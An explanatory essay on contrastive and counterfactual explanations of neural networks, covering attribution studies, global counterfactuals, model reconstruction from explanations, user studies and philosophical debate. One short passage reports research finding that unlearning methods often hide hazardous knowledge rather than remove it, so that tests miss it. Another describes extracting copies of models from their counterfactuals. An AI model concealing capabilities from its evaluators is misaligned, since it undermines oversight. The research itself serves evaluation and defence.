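The target's logit cancels, so unless the scores are rescaled first, the target affects the grouping only through the choice of sentences. Two foils end up close together when the words in these sentences have little effect on the difference between their logits. That would happen for any two tokens with nearly the same weights in the last layer, whatever the earlier layers do.

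Yin and Neubig compare their groups with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. GPT-2 uses the same numbers as weights in its last layer. The nearest neighbours of "she" by embedding include "he", "they" and "we", while its group contains only female pronouns, so the groups are not just a copy of similarities between the weights. But they still don't show which layers are responsible for a prediction. The name "Veronica" could favour "she" because an early layer marks the name as female, or because a late attention head attends to it, and both could produce the same heat map. Distinguishing these possibilities would require activation patching at the position of the name, layer by layer.

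Researchers may also read meaning into groups with hindsight. Yin and Neubig partly guarded against this by naming some grammatical distinctions in advance, but they give examples rather than measure how well the groups match. The "inanimate" group for "man" also contains "mouse" and "fish". One group for "five" is described as words that are not numbers, yet it includes "1" and "2", and "very common tokens" would describe it at least as well. They found no groups for grammatical number in pronouns and suggested afterwards that the choice of word usually depends on gender, or on whether a pronoun or a name is needed. This may be right, but a stricter test would use a fixed list of categories and compare the groups with ones made from shuffled explanations.

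### One change for many inputs

Researchers can also combine counterfactual inputs by looking for one change that alters the model's prediction for many people. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have studied these global counterfactuals far less than local ones.

A fixed change, such as adding £5,000 to every income, has an obvious drawback. It must be large enough for the person furthest from approval, and is then larger than necessary for everyone else. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, therefore fix only the direction of the change, δ, and let its size k vary:

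x′ = x + kδ

The program tries many random directions of the same size and keeps the one that changes the most predictions. Changing a category counts as 1 towards the size, and so does moving a number by a tenth of its range. For each input, the program then finds the smallest scaling factor k that changes the prediction. In one example with German credit data, changing the applicant's account status to a particular value reversed 81% of the refusals.

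The table compares the method with AReS, an earlier method that searches for if-then rules, by the share of neural networks' unfavourable predictions that each could reverse.

| Dataset | AReS | One direction | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS (reoffending)** | 51% | 66% | 70% |
| **German Credit** | 73% | 85% | 90% |
| **Default Credit** | 7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| **HELOC (credit risk)** | 5% | 93% | 95% |

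GLOBE-CE took less than ten seconds in each case, while AReS took between two minutes and almost three hours. Coverage matters because the average cost includes only the people whose prediction changes. On HELOC, the average cost was 1.0 with AReS and 4.3 with one direction. Someone who saw only the AReS figure would think that refusals were easy to reverse, but it covers only 5% of them.

Rules can mislead in a similar way when they don't show how many people they apply to. Ley and colleagues built a decision tree that required larger changes from men on average, but looked biased against women because one of the changes was of size 3 for women and 2 for men. 90% of the rejected women needed only a different change, of size 1, while 90% of the rejected men needed the change of size 2. Of eight machine learning practitioners who saw the AReS rules, seven reported a bias in the changes required,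 but none described it correctly. Of eight who saw the GLOBE-CE summary, which shows how many people each rule applies to, seven described it correctly.

Local contrastive reasons are tied to the actual case, so Geibinger and colleagues build global contrastive explanations by comparing two classes directly rather than pooling local explanations. For logical formulas, finding such a global explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a smallest sufficient reason for one prediction of a neural network.

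### Concepts behind a set of images

A direction in a table of data has a readable meaning, but a direction in pixel space usually does not. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use concepts such as "forest" or "harbour" instead. They start with a set of images that the network treats alike, such as all the deer it labels correctly or all the trucks it mislabels. The procedure is:

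1. Feed captions about each of 150 to 300 concepts to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to get a direction for each concept.
2. Translate the network's representation of an image into CLIP's space with a linear map.
3. Erase some of the concepts, translate the result back, and see whether the network's label changes.
4. Record the minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the label, and the minimal sets that preserve it when all other concepts are gone.
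5. Count how often each set occurs across the images, noting whether each concept was positively or negatively present.

The sets in step 4 are contrastive and sufficient reasons made of concepts, and one of the search algorithms uses the duality between them. Counting these sets separately for each behaviour is useful because total counts can miss differences between models. The two bank rules f and g had identical total counts of contrastive reasons, but among approvals alone, {2, 3} occurs only under f, while {1, 2} and {1, 3} occur only under g.

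Canizales and colleagues tested three kinds of image network on everyday objects and satellite photos. For most behaviours, ten or fewer sets of concepts were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts tended to cover the most. To check that the results did not depend on particular images, they split each collection of images randomly in half and compared the five most frequent sets from each half. In most cases, these sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. When images from different behaviours were mixed, the coverage of individual sets dropped, so the sets were at least partly specific to a behaviour.

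Covering every image with a few contrastive sets is less impressive when each image has many such sets. For cars that one network labelled correctly, the most thorough search found about 1,600 sets per image with one method of erasing concepts but only 56 with another, so the explanations partly reflect the erasure method.

The search also assumes that once the network gives the original label, restoring another erased concept never changes it. This lets a program test a set of concepts with a single run instead of trying every combination. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption held in their networks, but it can fail for concepts like the snow in the husky photo, which may change a close decision to "wolf" when restored.

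Some of the most frequent sets were strange. They linked satellite photos of annual crops to "fairy" and "coal", and ships to a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The network may rely on irrelevant cues, or the direction for "sausage" may carry other information that is lost when that direction is removed. Canizales and colleagues suspect that imprecise linear maps explain some of the odd results for one network, VGG19, but these examples come from CLIP itself. Adding sausages to photos of the sea would be a more direct test, like pasting the source tag into the photo of the Ferrari.

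### Rebuilding a model from counterfactuals

One can use a model's explanations to train a copy of the model instead of describing it. The share of inputs to which the copy and the original give the same label measures how much of the original's function the explanations convey. Most research on such copying treats it as a security risk, since a company that explains its decisions may let others copy its model.

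A counterfactual input gives more information about a model than an ordinary labelled example because it lies close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. The line from the original input to the nearest counterfactual also meets the boundary at a right angle. For a linear model, a single nearest counterfactual is therefore enough to determine the entire boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies how the number of queries needed to recover a linear model's exact parameters depends on the distance measure and on how far counterfactuals lie beyond the boundary.

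Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, copied small neural networks that offered counterfactuals only to rejected applicants. If one simply labels these counterfactuals "approved", training tends to push the copy's boundary away from them, into the region of rejected applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta instead penalised the copy only when it gave a counterfactual less than a 50% chance of approval. With 400 queries and a copy of the same design as the original, they got these rates of agreement:

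| Dataset | Simple labels, test data | New method, test data | New method, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult Income** | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| **COMPAS** | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| **Default Credit** | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| **HELOC** | 91% | 96% | 94% |

The random inputs come from the whole range of possible values, including combinations that may never occur in real data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, recommends this test for anyone who claims to have recovered a function, because ordinary test data can miss entire branches of a decision tree.

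Agreement also depends on the type of counterfactual. In a separate test on HELOC with 200 queries, agreement on test data was 96% with nearest counterfactuals but 82% with a method that uses an autoencoder to make counterfactuals realistic. Realistic counterfactuals often lie well inside the approved region, so they give less information about where the boundary is.

High agreement gets harder to reach as the number of features d grows. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, and its boundary is smooth, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected disagreement after n queries shrinks about as fast as

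n^(−2/(d−1))

Halving the disagreement takes twice as many queries with three features and about a thousand times as many with 21. The disagreement fell faster than this in simulations, but a photo has many thousands of features if each pixel counts as one.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses counterfactuals to help small models imitate larger ones from a few examples, and *COFFEQA* (2026) uses pairs of factual and counterfactual examples for questions with free-form answers. The aim in both cases is a cheaper model rather than a better understanding of the larger one.

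These copies don't necessarily work like the original. Dissanayake and Dutta also trained copies with an extra layer, and these agreed with the originals on 94% to 97% of the test data, almost as often as copies with the same design as the originals.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a program that reconstructs decision trees and random forests exactly. The program requests the nearest counterfactual to the centre of the input space, splits the space at the feature values that changed, and repeats this in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label. Once every part has a single label, the copy is certain to match the original everywhere.

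The method needs a guarantee that it will find a counterfactual in any region that contains one, which is available for trees but not for most large networks. It can also take many queries. Ten features with three thresholds each divide the space into more than a million boxes, and in the worst case each box needs its own query. In the experiments, though, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because many trees were redundant.

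A forest combines the outputs of many trees, while its copy is a single decision tree that follows one path of yes-or-no tests. A person who studies the copy can learn every label the forest assigns, but not how the forest's trees combine to produce those labels.

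## What people learn about a model from contrastive explanations

A program can combine thousands of explanations and track which input each one explains, but most people who use a model see only a few and have to generalise from them in their heads.

Suppose someone sees the husky photo with an explanation that attributes the label "husky" rather than "wolf" to the collar. The explanation may help them work out which label the network gave this photo. It may also help them predict how the network will label a new photo that comes without an explanation, such as one of a wolf wearing a collar. Or they may only feel that they understand the network.

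Studies measure all of these outcomes and often call them "understanding". Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output. Only predictions of new cases are evidence of function-level understanding, because an explanation can reveal the model's output for the case it explains, and people can feel they understand a model when they don't.

### Predicting the case that the explanation covers

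Yin and Neubig tested whether their heat maps help people predict GPT-2's choices. Participants read the beginning of a sentence, saw two possible next words, and chose the one they thought GPT-2 had preferred. Ten graduate students in machine learning each did this for ten pairs of easily confused words, with 40 sentences per pair, for a total of 4,000 judgments. GPT-2 had preferred the correct word in half of the sentences, so someone who always chose the correct word would have scored 50%.

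| Heat map | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Map rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| **Gradient × input, fact alone** | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| **Gradient × input, fact minus foil** | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| **Erasure, fact alone** | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| **Erasure, fact minus foil** | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

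Students answered more accurately with contrastive maps than with the corresponding single-word maps, and Yin and Neubig report that both gains were significant in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between word pairs. But the gains were only 13 and 12 more correct answers, with 800 judgments per condition. In a simple comparison that ignores differences between people and word pairs, gaps of this size would occur by chance about half the time. The students also did little better than chance on the sentences that GPT-2 got wrong, which matter most to someone looking for faults.

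Adding a foil to the erasure maps raised the share of maps that students found useful by 18 percentage points, but the share of correct predictions by only 1.5 points.

The students saw the heat map while they predicted GPT-2's choice. Other researchers had advised against this for explanations that can reveal the output. Yin and Neubig thought heat maps were unlikely to reveal it, and they wanted to know whether a map helps people predict the choice in the sentence it explains. But a map that marks "teenagers" as evidence for the model's choice is a strong hint that GPT-2 chose "themselves" over "herself". The study therefore shows, at best, that the maps helped people a little to recognise a decision GPT-2 had already made. It didn't test whether people who had seen the maps could then predict GPT-2's choices without one.

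In an experiment on self-driving cars, Omeiza and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with plain answers to "why?", according to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. The two groups did not differ significantly in understanding, but the contrastive group was significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This makes sense, since blame depends on how what a driver did compares with the alternatives.

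### Predicting new cases

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanations, and another got an importance score for each feature. A third got ordinary counterfactuals, each describing one changed house that would cross a price threshold. The last group got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature.

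In the first part, participants saw the AI's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The group given ordinary counterfactuals also did better, but not significantly (p = 0.079). In the second part, participants saw only a house's features and estimated what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly.

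Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations clearly improve understanding of the model, but the second part of their study, which tests this more directly, doesn't support that conclusion. In the first part, the AI's price was on the screen, so people could do better by staying closer to it. The interval group did rely on the AI more in a third part, where participants chose whether to use its estimate or their own, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Still, each group had only about 60 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement in how well people predicted the AI.

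*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with photos of huskies and wolves that separates learning from testing more cleanly. Participants first saw five photos with the network's labels, and some also got explanations. They then predicted the network's labels for seven new photos. The researchers had trained the network on a biased set of photos, so people who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would predict its labels badly. One group got uninformative explanations, to check whether any explanation helps just by making people pay more attention. This group predicted worse than people who got no explanations, so a misleading heat map can be worse than none.

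Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. These explanations have no explicit foil, but the study tested predictions about new cases. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants made these predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

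People predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately with the explanation than without it, and Hong and Roth found support for this in the reasons participants wrote down for their guesses. However, the new questions were close variants of the explained one, and participants could read the explanation while predicting. The result therefore shows that explanations help people predict answers to similar questions, but it doesn't show that people learned how the model behaves in general.

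Hong and Roth also used language models as judges in place of people. Explanations from three models raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to predict an answer, so part of this gain may come from declining less often. The gain also depended strongly on the judge's ability, so the result from one judge doesn't show how much the explanations would help a person.

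### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Someone can know which features matter to a classifier without being able to predict every label. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this kind of knowledge with computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and block shape also correlated with its class, but its posture and the background did not.

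Because a program generated the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the network's predictions changed. Changing the legs altered 42% of the predictions, changing the colour altered 7%, and changing the shape altered 4%.

They divided 240 people into three groups, of whom 192 remained after they excluded those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. The first group saw no explanations, only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how confidently the network had assigned them to each class. The second saw rows of counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. The third saw pictures with highlighted regions for concepts that a program had found in the network's activations. Everyone then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would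 give 50%:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legs** | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| **Colour** | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| **Block shape** | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| **Background** | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| **Posture** | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **All** | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

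Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which anyone can make by running the network on some pictures. They helped people notice the role of the legs and the colour, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned these separate comparisons. The colour result matters most in practice because this bias was hard to see in the grid.

The counterfactuals did worse for the background. They changed it very slightly along with the relevant attributes, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that the network used the background. That answer is more reasonable than its scoring suggests, because changing the background altered 2.6% of the predictions, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape, although the effect had no consistent direction.

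This setup was close to a best case for counterfactual pictures. The network was invertible, meaning that it could also run backwards and turn a changed representation into a picture, so no separate generator could add features of its own. People still had difficulty, partly because of how they generalised. Some expected a relevant attribute to hold in every picture, and reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals came in both colours. Most of them missed the colour bias. Others realised that colour could be a tendency with exceptions. Knowledge of a large network usually has to take this form too.

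### Feeling that one understands

Luss and colleagues asked people how useful they found contrastive explanations of face photos. They ran two surveys, each with 100 people who worked in information technology. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw a photo with a label such as "young male who is smiling" and one explanation. The participant rated the explanation on a five-step scale, from not understanding it to completely understanding which features the system had used, then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added.

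The contrastive explanations did slightly better than Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and highlights the most important regions. The second survey showed the two parts of the contrastive explanation separately. The advantage came mainly from the pertinent negatives, which are attributes whose absence supports the label. The pertinent positives, which show a sufficient part of the photo, did about as well as Grad-CAM.

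The pertinent negatives were in words, while the other explanations marked parts of the photo, so participants may have preferred the words rather than the contrast. The words could also be unreliable. For example, the classifier that detected oval faces was only 63.7% accurate, and participants had no way to know this. They also never had to predict anything. Their ratings are useful for designing an interface because they show what people like, but they don't show whether participants learned anything true about the model.

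Chromik, Eiband and colleagues checked such ratings against a test in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something like a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Participants explored a random forest that used seven features to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value. Participants could load more requests and try out invented ones. SHAP values compare each prediction with the average prediction, not with a foil that the user has chosen.

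The researchers studied 107 people online and another 40 with a moderator present. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| **After seeing predictions without explanations** | 4.33 | |
| **After exploring the explanations** | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| **After writing down how the model works** | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| **After answering test questions** | 4.63 | 4.10 |
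| **After seeing their test results** | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's prediction in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 72% of the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, and the average rating fell below what it had been before they saw any explanations.

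The illusion is clear, but the test does not show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who took it had seen them. Participants had also seen many predictions, which could explain why they did better than chance.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the generalising went wrong. They looked for patterns in the colours, noticed an outlier and turned it into a rule. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which missed the effect of another feature. Some also assumed that increasing a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. They understood the individual explanations but found it hard to judge which ones were typical. The bank rules f and g showed that information is lost when people forget which input each explanation belongs to, and people who remember only a few striking cases lose much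 more.

### Contrasts that teach the task

An explanation can also improve people's own decisions, whether or not they understand the model better. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied this by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without help from a simulated AI, then five more alone. The AI was right 71% of the time, and people without help about 30%.

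The foil was the exercise an average person would probably choose. To predict it, the researchers trained a second model on choices people had made without help. The main model scores each exercise by a weighted sum over its intensity, the person's goals and their preferences. Subtracting the foil's contributions from those of the fact leaves only the points on which the two exercises differ, as with logit differences. GPT-4 then turned these differences into sentences. In one case, the AI recommended pilates for a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the explanation, resistance training, the likely human choice, might build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

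The table gives the results for the 628 people in the analysis, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32% | |
| **Explanation of the AI's choice only** | 39% | 58% |
| **Contrast with a random exercise** | 41% | 54% |
| **Contrast with the participant's own first choice** | 43% | 59% |
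| **Contrast with the predicted human choice** | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more when explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the choice they were predicted to make than when explanations covered the AI's choice alone. The advantage over contrasts with a random foil was less certain (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this is because even a random exercise usually suited the person in some way. They expect the choice of foil to matter more in medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd.

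This study is the best evidence here that people can learn something from contrastive explanations that carries over to new cases. It measured how well people chose exercises, not how well they understood the AI. But the AI's correct suggestions came from a scoring rule based on an expert's judgments, so people who got better at choosing exercises also got better at predicting the rule's output. However, the rule is a weighted sum of a few features that people can easily put into words, unlike the function of a deep network.

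Participants did not learn to recognise the AI's mistakes. They followed its wrong suggestions just as often with contrastive explanations as with ordinary ones. The study's design made these mistakes hard to spot, because the AI's wrong suggestion was the error people were likely to make themselves, and the foil was an even worse choice.

How competent people felt was again a poor guide to how much they learned, with no correlation between the two. People who saw the contrast only after making their own choice felt less competent than those who saw a predicted foil from the start, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

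### Which foil did the questioner have in mind?

People often leave the foil unsaid, and an answer to the wrong contrast can be correct but useless. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he famously replied that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

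Besch and Gerstenberg investigated how listeners work out the intended foil in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026). They wrote 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. About a quarter of the 200 participants read questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The rest read the same scenarios, but one group said what they expected to happen next, another which alternative was most similar to what happened, and a third what could have happened instead.

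The last of these judgments predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The order matters because people learn something from the event itself. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, so readers might expect him to act. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, the natural alternative is for her to have turned on the air conditioning.

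Explanation methods usually pick a foil based on the model, for instance the class with the second-highest logit or the one the model would predict after the smallest change to the input. Neither rule depends on what the questioner knows. A network may rank "malamute" just behind "husky" for a hiker's photo, although the hiker is asking because they thought they had seen a wolf.

Language models might guess the foil better because they can read the question in context. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four of them, drawing 50 answers per scenario. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5, where guessing would match in about 5. Newer models may do better. The task was simpler than a real conversation because the human participants had only three alternatives to choose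 from, but harder because they could not hear which word the questioner stressed.

Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. A program that explains a classifier could also prompt users with "rather than what?" before it computes anything. This would add a step, but a less demanding one than making the whole decision themselves first, which Buçinca's participants found discouraging.

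## Whether understanding a network requires mechanisms and general principles

A foil makes a why-question easier to answer by narrowing down which facts matter, but it can also exclude the facts the questioner most needs. Partly for this reason, some philosophers argue that comparing outputs is not enough to explain a network. Some of them want an account of how the network's parts work together, and others want principles that hold for many networks.

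### What a contrast takes for granted

Räz compares several questions that a rejected loan applicant could ask. One is which inputs close to the applicant's own would get a different decision. The answer, such as a higher income, describes changes to the applicant and treats the classifier as fixed. But the applicant may have better reason to ask which classifier the bank used. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simple model that people can read sometimes performs as well as an opaque one. If that is true here, the applicant may be able to challenge the decision because the bank used an opaque model, and would not learn this from a list of changes to their file.

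Räz also thinks that someone who asks which input led to the decision is asking for part of an explanation, even though the question involves no alternative. The answer can matter a lot. If the bank has recorded the applicant's income as £3,000 instead of £30,000, seeing that figure is enough to reveal the mistake.

These examples count more against explanations that only change the input than against contrastive explanations in general. Someone who learns which classifier the bank used can then ask why the bank used it rather than a simpler one, and that question also has a fact and a foil. Räz himself recommends contrasts between models and between sets of training data. For the husky network, one could train more copies on photos without snow. If only the copies trained on photos with snow label huskies in snow as wolves, the training photos explain the difference.

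### If one knew the whole function

He also argues that function-level understanding can make separate counterfactual explanations unnecessary, because complete knowledge of the predictor function F entails the answer to every question about changed inputs. This works for the bank rule f, which requires an income and either savings or a guarantor. Anyone who remembers the rule can tell an applicant with savings but no income that an income would be enough, and can do the same for every other kind of applicant.

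The argument depends on F being simple enough to grasp. Räz accepts that it may not be, in which case people have to rely on approximations or particular counterfactuals. Even someone who has F in full may be unable to work out an answer that follows from it. The parameters of a neural network determine F completely, yet finding a smallest sufficient reason from them is one of the hardest problems in the complexity results above. F also contains no information about the layers.

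The meaning of "simple enough" is also unclear. Räz doubts that anyone can give formal criteria for it, because there are several kinds of simplicity. The rule "at least 10 of 20 favourable features" fits on one line, but a list of the smallest feature combinations that satisfy it has 184,756 entries. Whether a person can understand F therefore depends on the description used.

An explanation has to be both understandable and true, but Räz sees a tension between these requirements because making an explanation easier to understand usually means leaving out or distorting some facts. Rudin proposes avoiding this problem by using only models that are simple from the start. Räz accepts this for tabular data, where a 2021 comparison suggested that simple models perform about as well as complex ones. For other kinds of data, he worries that a simpler model would predict less accurately and so capture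 less about the world.

### Explaining why by explaining how

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers explain different aspects of a system separately and never find out how it works as a whole. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, reports that Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by looking for functional organisation.

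Rabiza bases a method on the philosophy of biology, where a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Researchers break the behaviour down into simpler operations (decomposition) and find the part that performs each one (localisation). They may then combine their findings into a working model (recomposition). For example, in a 2021 project at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied how a group of neurons in the image network InceptionV1 detects curves, aiming to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. Recomposition is a demanding test because a part built from a wrong or incomplete account will probably not work.

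The small comparing and counting networks show that explanations of single outputs can leave a network's organisation unknown. Research on unlearning gives a practical reason to understand that organisation even when the outputs are known. Unlearning methods try to make a language model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and researchers usually check the result by asking the model test questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual neurons helped show how.

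A model that lacks a fact and a model that suppresses it can fail the same test question, but only the second might reveal the fact in response to an unusual prompt or after a little more training. Nobody can record a language model's outputs for every possible prompt, so evidence about its mechanism can help people anticipate outputs they haven't seen. That evidence is useful even to someone who cares only about how the model maps inputs to outputs.

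### When there are too many parts

But decomposition may not always be possible. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that in many large networks, what one part does depends on so many others that the number of interactions to check becomes enormous. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Removing them one at a time takes 144 experiments, removing every pair takes 10,296, and removing every group of three takes 487,344. Single removals are not enough, because the backup name movers took over only when other heads were gone.

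The proposed alternative is to explain a network's behaviour by its topology, including the number of units and how they are connected, or by the overall shape of the data. Rabiza uses a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. A structural property explains a behaviour if the network has the property and shows the behaviour, if it would have behaved differently with a different structure, and if that fact answers the question being asked. So the explanation is general but still contrastive.

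In a small example from Chris Olah, a network classifies a single number x. Class A consists of the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B of those from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so B lies on both sides of A. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, whose output can only rise, or only fall, as x increases. The unit's outputs for A then lie between its outputs for the two halves of B, and the last layer, which can draw only one boundary, can't separate the classes. Two units are enough, because one can switch on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2, and x belongs to A if the first is on and the second is off. So the network fails because it has one hidden unit rather than two.

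This explanation holds whatever the network's parameters are, unlike any explanation that describes a circuit. But it doesn't support Rabiza's conclusion that a network with two or more hidden units would classify the data accurately. Two units make this possible, but training still has to find suitable parameters. The argument also depends on the type of unit, since a single unit that computed x² would separate the classes, with x² at most 1/9 for A and at least 4/9 for B.

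A more basic limitation is that topology mostly explains which tasks a network can or can't perform. A network that recognises dogs and one that recognises musical instruments may have the same units and connections, so topology can't explain why the first labelled a photo "husky" rather than "wolf". Rabiza presents topological explanations partly as a complement to mechanistic ones, and the example fits that view better than the view that they can replace mechanistic ones.

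### What general principles would explain

For Räz, general explanations include theories of why networks generalise, why training succeeds, and which functions networks can represent. The puzzle about generalisation is why networks with so many parameters mostly don't overfit.

One kind of answer is that a network with many parameters can still be simple in the sense that matters. A standard theorem makes this precise. Before looking at the training examples, choose a code that describes every possible classifier as a string of bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. Suppose the trained network has a description of b bits and an error rate of Ê on n training examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error rate E on new examples from the same source then satisfies

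E ≤ Ê + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Describing a network by listing its million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits. With a million training photos and a δ of 5%, the square root is then 2.35, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. But if the network has a description of only 100,000 bits, the square root is 0.19, so the error rate on new photos is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training photos. The length of the description matters, not the number of parameters.

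Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorems of this kind account for the apparently paradoxical behaviour of deep networks, and that other kinds of model behave this way too. In his view, a very flexible model can still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. The theorem doesn't explain why training would produce this preference, so a full answer also needs a theory of training. Some researchers think much is still unexplained. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in the essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, links to a separate list of things a mental model of deep learning must account for.

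A theory of generalisation would cover more networks than any circuit, but we might learn little from it about a particular network. The formula above, for example, contains nothing about snow or collars. Räz hopes an explanation of generalisation would show when networks rely on spurious features, but a guarantee like this one can't do that, because it only covers new examples from the same source. The source tag on some of the PASCAL VOC horse photos would be about as common in new photos from the same source, so a classifier that relied on it could still do well. Detecting such a problem would require a theory of which features training favours. Räz allows for this when he suggests the eventual explanation may have to describe the kinds of features and data for which deep networks work well.

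Training raises a puzzle of its own. It changes the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the error, so it could get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if much better parameters exist elsewhere. A tiny network shows how it might avoid this. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is

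(ab − 1)²

The error is zero if a and b are both 1 or both −1, but it is 1 halfway between these points, where both are 0. The gradient there is zero, but training can still escape, because raising a and b together reduces the error. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the error is zero too. With small enough steps, training therefore finds a perfect solution from almost any starting point.

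Räz calls results about such simplified networks how-possibly explanations. They show how training could succeed, but not that it succeeds for the same reason in deep networks with nonlinear steps. He takes the same view of the theorems about which functions networks can represent. According to an early theorem, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. But the number of parameters required in the early results could grow exponentially with the size of the input, and these results don't show that training would find the right parameters. More recent work has made the assumptions of both kinds of result more realistic.

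### How deep does an explanation need to be?

Local contrasts can still be adequate for some purposes. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Stefan Buijsman (2022) treats an explanation as a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases. An explanation is deeper if it is more accurate, covers a wider range of cases or uses more abstract variables. For example, "an income of £45,000 would have been enough" covers one alternative, "any income above £45,000" covers many, and the bank's complete rule covers every applicant. By this standard, a list of the activations behind one refusal could be a shallower explanation than the rule, even though it describes more of the network's interior.

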